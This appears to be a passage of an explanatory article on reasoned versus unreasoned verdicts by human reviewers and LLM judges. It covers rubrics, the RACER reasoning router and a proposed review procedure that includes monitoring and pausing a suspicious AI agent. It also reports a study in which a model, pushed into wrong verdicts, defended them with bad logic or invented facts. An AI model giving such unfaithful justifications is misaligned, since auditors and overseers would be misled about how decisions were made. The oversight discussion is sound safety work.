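On math and code, a developer could accept the verdict when the overseer reaches the same one with and without giving reasons, and use the reasoned verdict when the two differ. On everyday chat, the reasoned verdict is only slightly more accurate than chance when the two differ, so a person should check those cases. On difficult chat, agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because both verdicts are often wrong in the same way.

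When the same person judges a case twice, the second verdict is never independent of the first. A team could instead have one reviewer explain their verdict and another judge without explaining, but then any disagreement may come from differences between the reviewers rather than from giving reasons. The team would need many cases to tell these two causes apart.

### Rating the parts before the whole

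Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend the opposite order to Singer and LeMahieu. Their mediating assessments protocol, which they describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, is a method for business decisions such as whether to buy another company. It has three rules:

- Choose a handful of important qualities in advance.
- Rate each quality separately, using only the facts about that quality, and don't let people see one another's ratings first.
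- Discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are in, unless someone finds a fact that settles it, such as accounting fraud.

The protocol comes from research on job interviews. In 1956, Kahneman noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of Israeli army recruits poorly predicted how well the recruits later did. He had interviewers rate six traits separately instead, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

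Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony think the protocol works because people form an impression quickly, change it slowly and then notice whatever fits it. NZ Herald quotes Kahneman as saying that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition". Intuition still has a role afterwards. The designers advise against combining the ratings with fixed weights, because an experienced person may notice how the qualities interact. So a code reviewer who followed the protocol could still reject a patch that scored well on every quality.

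This seems to conflict with Wilson and Schooler's study of college courses, in which students who evaluated every attribute made choices that agreed less with the course evaluations. But the interviewers' unaided impressions were poor to begin with, so separate ratings could not make them much worse. Kahneman had also chosen a few traits to rate, whereas the students had to evaluate every attribute, whether or not it mattered. If these differences explain the results, separate ratings should help most when unaided judgment is unreliable and the team knows which qualities matter.

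Dozens of studies support structured interviews, but there is much less evidence for using the protocol in other decisions. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol and believes it improved some of its investments, but they say measuring the effect will take years.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests whether model judges can tell if an explanation of a denied request gives advice that would work. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of overall quality separated good explanations from bad ones better when it first answered specific questions about each explanation. It scored 0.94 with the questions and 0.89 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

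The choice of specific question mattered more. Asking whether the advice would work gave a score of 0.97 for Luna, but asking whether the stated reasons were true was almost useless because judges said yes to nearly everything.

### Structured grading and rubrics

Model judges that grade mathematics also seem to benefit from structure. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, compares ways of grading competition solutions that people had already graded. Letting judges reason freely often made their grades less consistent and had no significant effect on how well those grades matched the human ones. Structured reasoning often improved the match, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

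The best method overall was for the judge to compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. This ranked among the top three methods for all five models and first for three. More elaborate procedures, including debates between models, did worse. The venture capital firm that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe likewise compares each company founder with named founders it has already assessed, instead of deciding whether someone is "an A, a B, or a C".

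These results don't contradict the large gains from free reasoning that Jayarao and colleagues found on math. Their judges had to pick the better of two answers, which one calculation can settle. Calculation can't settle how much an error matters, which a grader who gives partial credit also has to decide.

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into simpler ones. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) contrasts this approach with unconstrained holistic scoring. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 13 models compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. Even the best judges had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Feng and colleagues think that judges without a rubric use different criteria for different pairs. Having a judge write its own rubric reduced order-related inconsistency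 by 16.1% and contradictory rankings by 11.0%, while more reasoning helped only a little.

Consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) finds that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. The judges may have applied the clearer wording the same way without getting closer to what people meant by it. The paper also describes research in which examples and added context tended to bring models' judgments closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away.

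Judging one criterion at a time usually works better than judging them all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. When Zhang, Li and colleagues put all the criteria into one request, accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Separate requests cost more, and combining the criteria did less harm with the larger judge.

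The best scale depends on what the verdict is for. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people and model judges agreed about 20 percentage points more when each criterion had only a yes-or-no answer than when the scale allowed partial credit. Some of that increase is due to chance, since judges with fewer options agree by accident more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that training on scores from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores weren't consistently more accurate. Finer scores produced fewer ties, so the models had more differences to learn from.

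With a good rubric, model judges can come close to experts. *PRBench* (2025) uses detailed rubrics from experts to grade answers to professional questions. On 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.61 versus 0.59). This shows that the model could apply the criteria, but not that the criteria covered everything that makes an answer good.

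### Choosing which verdicts need reasoning

Reasoning takes a lot of compute and doesn't always help, so a developer may want it for only some verdicts. Zhang and colleagues, who compared judges with and without reasoning, built a router called RACER to make this choice. It is a small neural network that takes a prompt and two answers and determines whether the judge should reason about them.

A basic router would maximize average accuracy on its training data while keeping the average cost within a budget. But it may later meet cases that are harder or more expensive to judge. RACER therefore plans for the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training data:

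maximize over π: min over ρ̃ in U of E[r(z, a, l)]

subject to: max over ρ̃ in U of E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is a prompt with its two answers, and l records which answer is better.
- a is the router's decision, 1 to reason and 0 not to.
- π is the router's policy, which gives the probability of each decision for a given z.
- r is 1 if the judge's verdict is correct in the chosen mode and 0 if it isn't.
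- c is the cost of the verdict as a multiple of the cost without reasoning, and C is the budget.
- E is the average over cases from the mix ρ̃ and over the router's decisions.
- U is the set of mixes that satisfy Σ ρ̃(i) ln(ρ̃(i)/ρₙ(i)) ≤ δ, where ρₙ gives every training example equal weight and δ sets how far a mix can depart from that.

In practice, RACER approximates the worst mix by giving example i a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ), where r̄ is the average accuracy. A smaller τ puts more weight on the failures. If the judge is right on 80% of examples and τ is 1, each wrong verdict counts about 2.72 times as much as a right one, so the weighted accuracy that RACER optimizes is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.72), or about 60%. When RACER checks the budget, it gives extra weight in the same way to examples that use more of it.

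Zhang and colleagues tested RACER on three benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, with a budget of four times the cost of judging without reasoning:

| Judge | RACER's accuracy | RACER's cost | Accuracy of the best competing router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2% | 3.6 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 3.4 | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 3.9 | 88.9% |

RACER also beat a router that used reasoning equally often but chose the cases at random. On new cases similar to its training data, it matched and often exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning, with about half the computation. It can exceed that accuracy because it can skip reasoning where reasoning would lower accuracy.

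Guarding against high reasoning costs can make a router less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained routers on safety prompts, where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as not reasoning, and tested them on data where it cost 4.7 times as much. A version that guarded only against high costs stayed within its budget but was less accurate than versions that didn't guard against them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if δ is too large, the router limits cost so strictly that it uses reasoning too little.

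The worst mix only reweights examples that RACER has already seen, so it doesn't protect against an entirely new kind of case. Training RACER also requires knowing which verdicts were right, which a team can often find out for code by running tests, but not for tone. RACER's objective counts only correct verdicts, so it doesn't account for the confidence information a developer loses when reasoning narrows the judge's score distribution. These experiments involved only models, so using a router to decide when a person should give reasons would be an extrapolation.

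### A review procedure for three kinds of work

Suppose the online shop's AI system writes code, replies to complaints and works as an agent with access to the order database. The shop's team needs a different procedure for each task.

For code, reviewers should give reasons before the final verdict. The reviewer first marks the patch "approve", "reject" or "unsure" without comment. The reviewer then answers questions on a form, one at a time, such as which line prevents a second charge and what will happen if two requests arrive 0.2 seconds apart. Finally, the reviewer runs a test to check the prediction before giving a final verdict.

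If the reviewer's verdict changes from "approve" to "reject" because the test failed, the team sends the patch back to be fixed. If it changes from "reject" to "approve", a second reviewer checks the patch without seeing the first reviewer's reasons, since the first may have argued themselves out of a justified suspicion. A model judge can also review the patch with and without reasoning. If its two verdicts differ, the team starts from the verdict it reached with reasoning but runs more tests.

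When raters judge tone, the team should collect their verdicts without reasons. Three raters each choose the better of two replies to an angry customer, and the majority decides. A second group of raters judges a small sample of the same pairs but writes reasons before choosing. If the second group's choices often differ from the majority's, the team keeps the majority verdicts for now and asks some customers which replies they prefer. The customers' answers would show whether writing reasons had distorted the second group's judgment or helped it notice something the first group missed.

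A reviewer who sees an agent behave suspiciously should be able to pause it without giving a reason. The reviewer marks the moment that looked odd, then goes through a fixed list of observable actions, such as whether the agent opened records it didn't need. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) uses a similar approach to score the values that agents display, with instructions to judge only observable behavior and not guess at hidden intent. Its model judge gave exactly the same score as people on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they differed, the model most often gave full credit where people gave half, so a model shouldn't be able to clear a session that a person has flagged.

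The team should investigate a session if either the first impression or the explained verdict flags it, even if the other does not. Suppose first impressions flag 60 sessions, of which 13 are bad, and explained verdicts flag 40, also with 13 bad ones. If 25 sessions appear on both lists, 10 of them bad, then investigating both lists means checking 75 sessions and finding 16 bad ones. That is 35 more checks and three more bad sessions than with explained verdicts alone, or about 12 extra checks for each additional bad session. The rule is worthwhile if missing a bad session is worse than doing 12 extra checks.

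Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly on other tasks:

| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model judge reasons about code | Models picking the better of two answers | Tested on this task |
| Reviewers point to the line that supports their verdict | People quoting web pages to support a label | Tested on another task |
| Reviewers answer set questions before an overall verdict | People interviewing recruits, models rating explanations | Tested on other tasks |
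| Reviewers predict a result and test it | None that measures verdicts | Extrapolated |
| Raters judge tone without giving reasons | People rating jams, posters and teachers | Tested on other tasks |
| Reviewers can flag an agent before describing what it did | People recognizing faces after describing them | Extrapolated |
| Disagreement between two verdicts triggers a check | Models judging with and without reasoning | Calculated from test results for models, extrapolated to people |

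### Auditing verdicts that come without reasons

One objection is that nobody can audit the verdicts on tone, because the raters don't record how they decided. McDonnell and colleagues had a similar problem in a pilot study that compared crowd workers' labels for 70 web pages with existing expert labels. The workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the experts. The experts had recorded only their labels, so the researchers never found out why the labels differed, and they switched to different data.

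Reasons might help auditors, but they don't guarantee a sound audit. Devasier forced LLaDA-8B to accept wrong verdicts on claims, then had it write the justifications. The model defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, mostly with bad logic or invented facts. In those cases, an auditor would have found a reason for the verdict that had nothing to do with how the model reached it.

An auditor can also learn a lot from verdicts alone. The team could look for patterns such as a preference for longer replies, mix in pairs for which customers have already shown a clear preference, and repeat some pairs a few weeks later. Feng and colleagues audited model judges by consistency alone, without reasons or human labels. Their consistency scores ranked judges in much the same order as two benchmarks that measure accuracy, with correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. But a consistency check would miss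 some faults, such as always preferring the longer answer.

The auditor must also collect the verdicts properly. Developers often read a model judge's verdict from the probabilities of the first token it would write, which takes little compute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges didn't start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs of answers. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly gave whichever answer came first. On these pairs, swapping the answers changed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. Overall accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so a developer might never notice the problem. But an auditor using this method would conclude that the judge was far more biased toward the first answer than it was. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often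 a judge starts with its verdict.

Audits based on patterns across many verdicts can't settle whether a particular decision was right. If the team shuts down an agent or rejects an employee's patch, the people affected need specific reasons they can respond to. Kutlu and colleagues point out that reasons let workers who disagree with a supposedly correct label appeal it. The team can require reasons only when someone appeals, rather than for every verdict. A second reviewer should then judge the case before reading those reasons.
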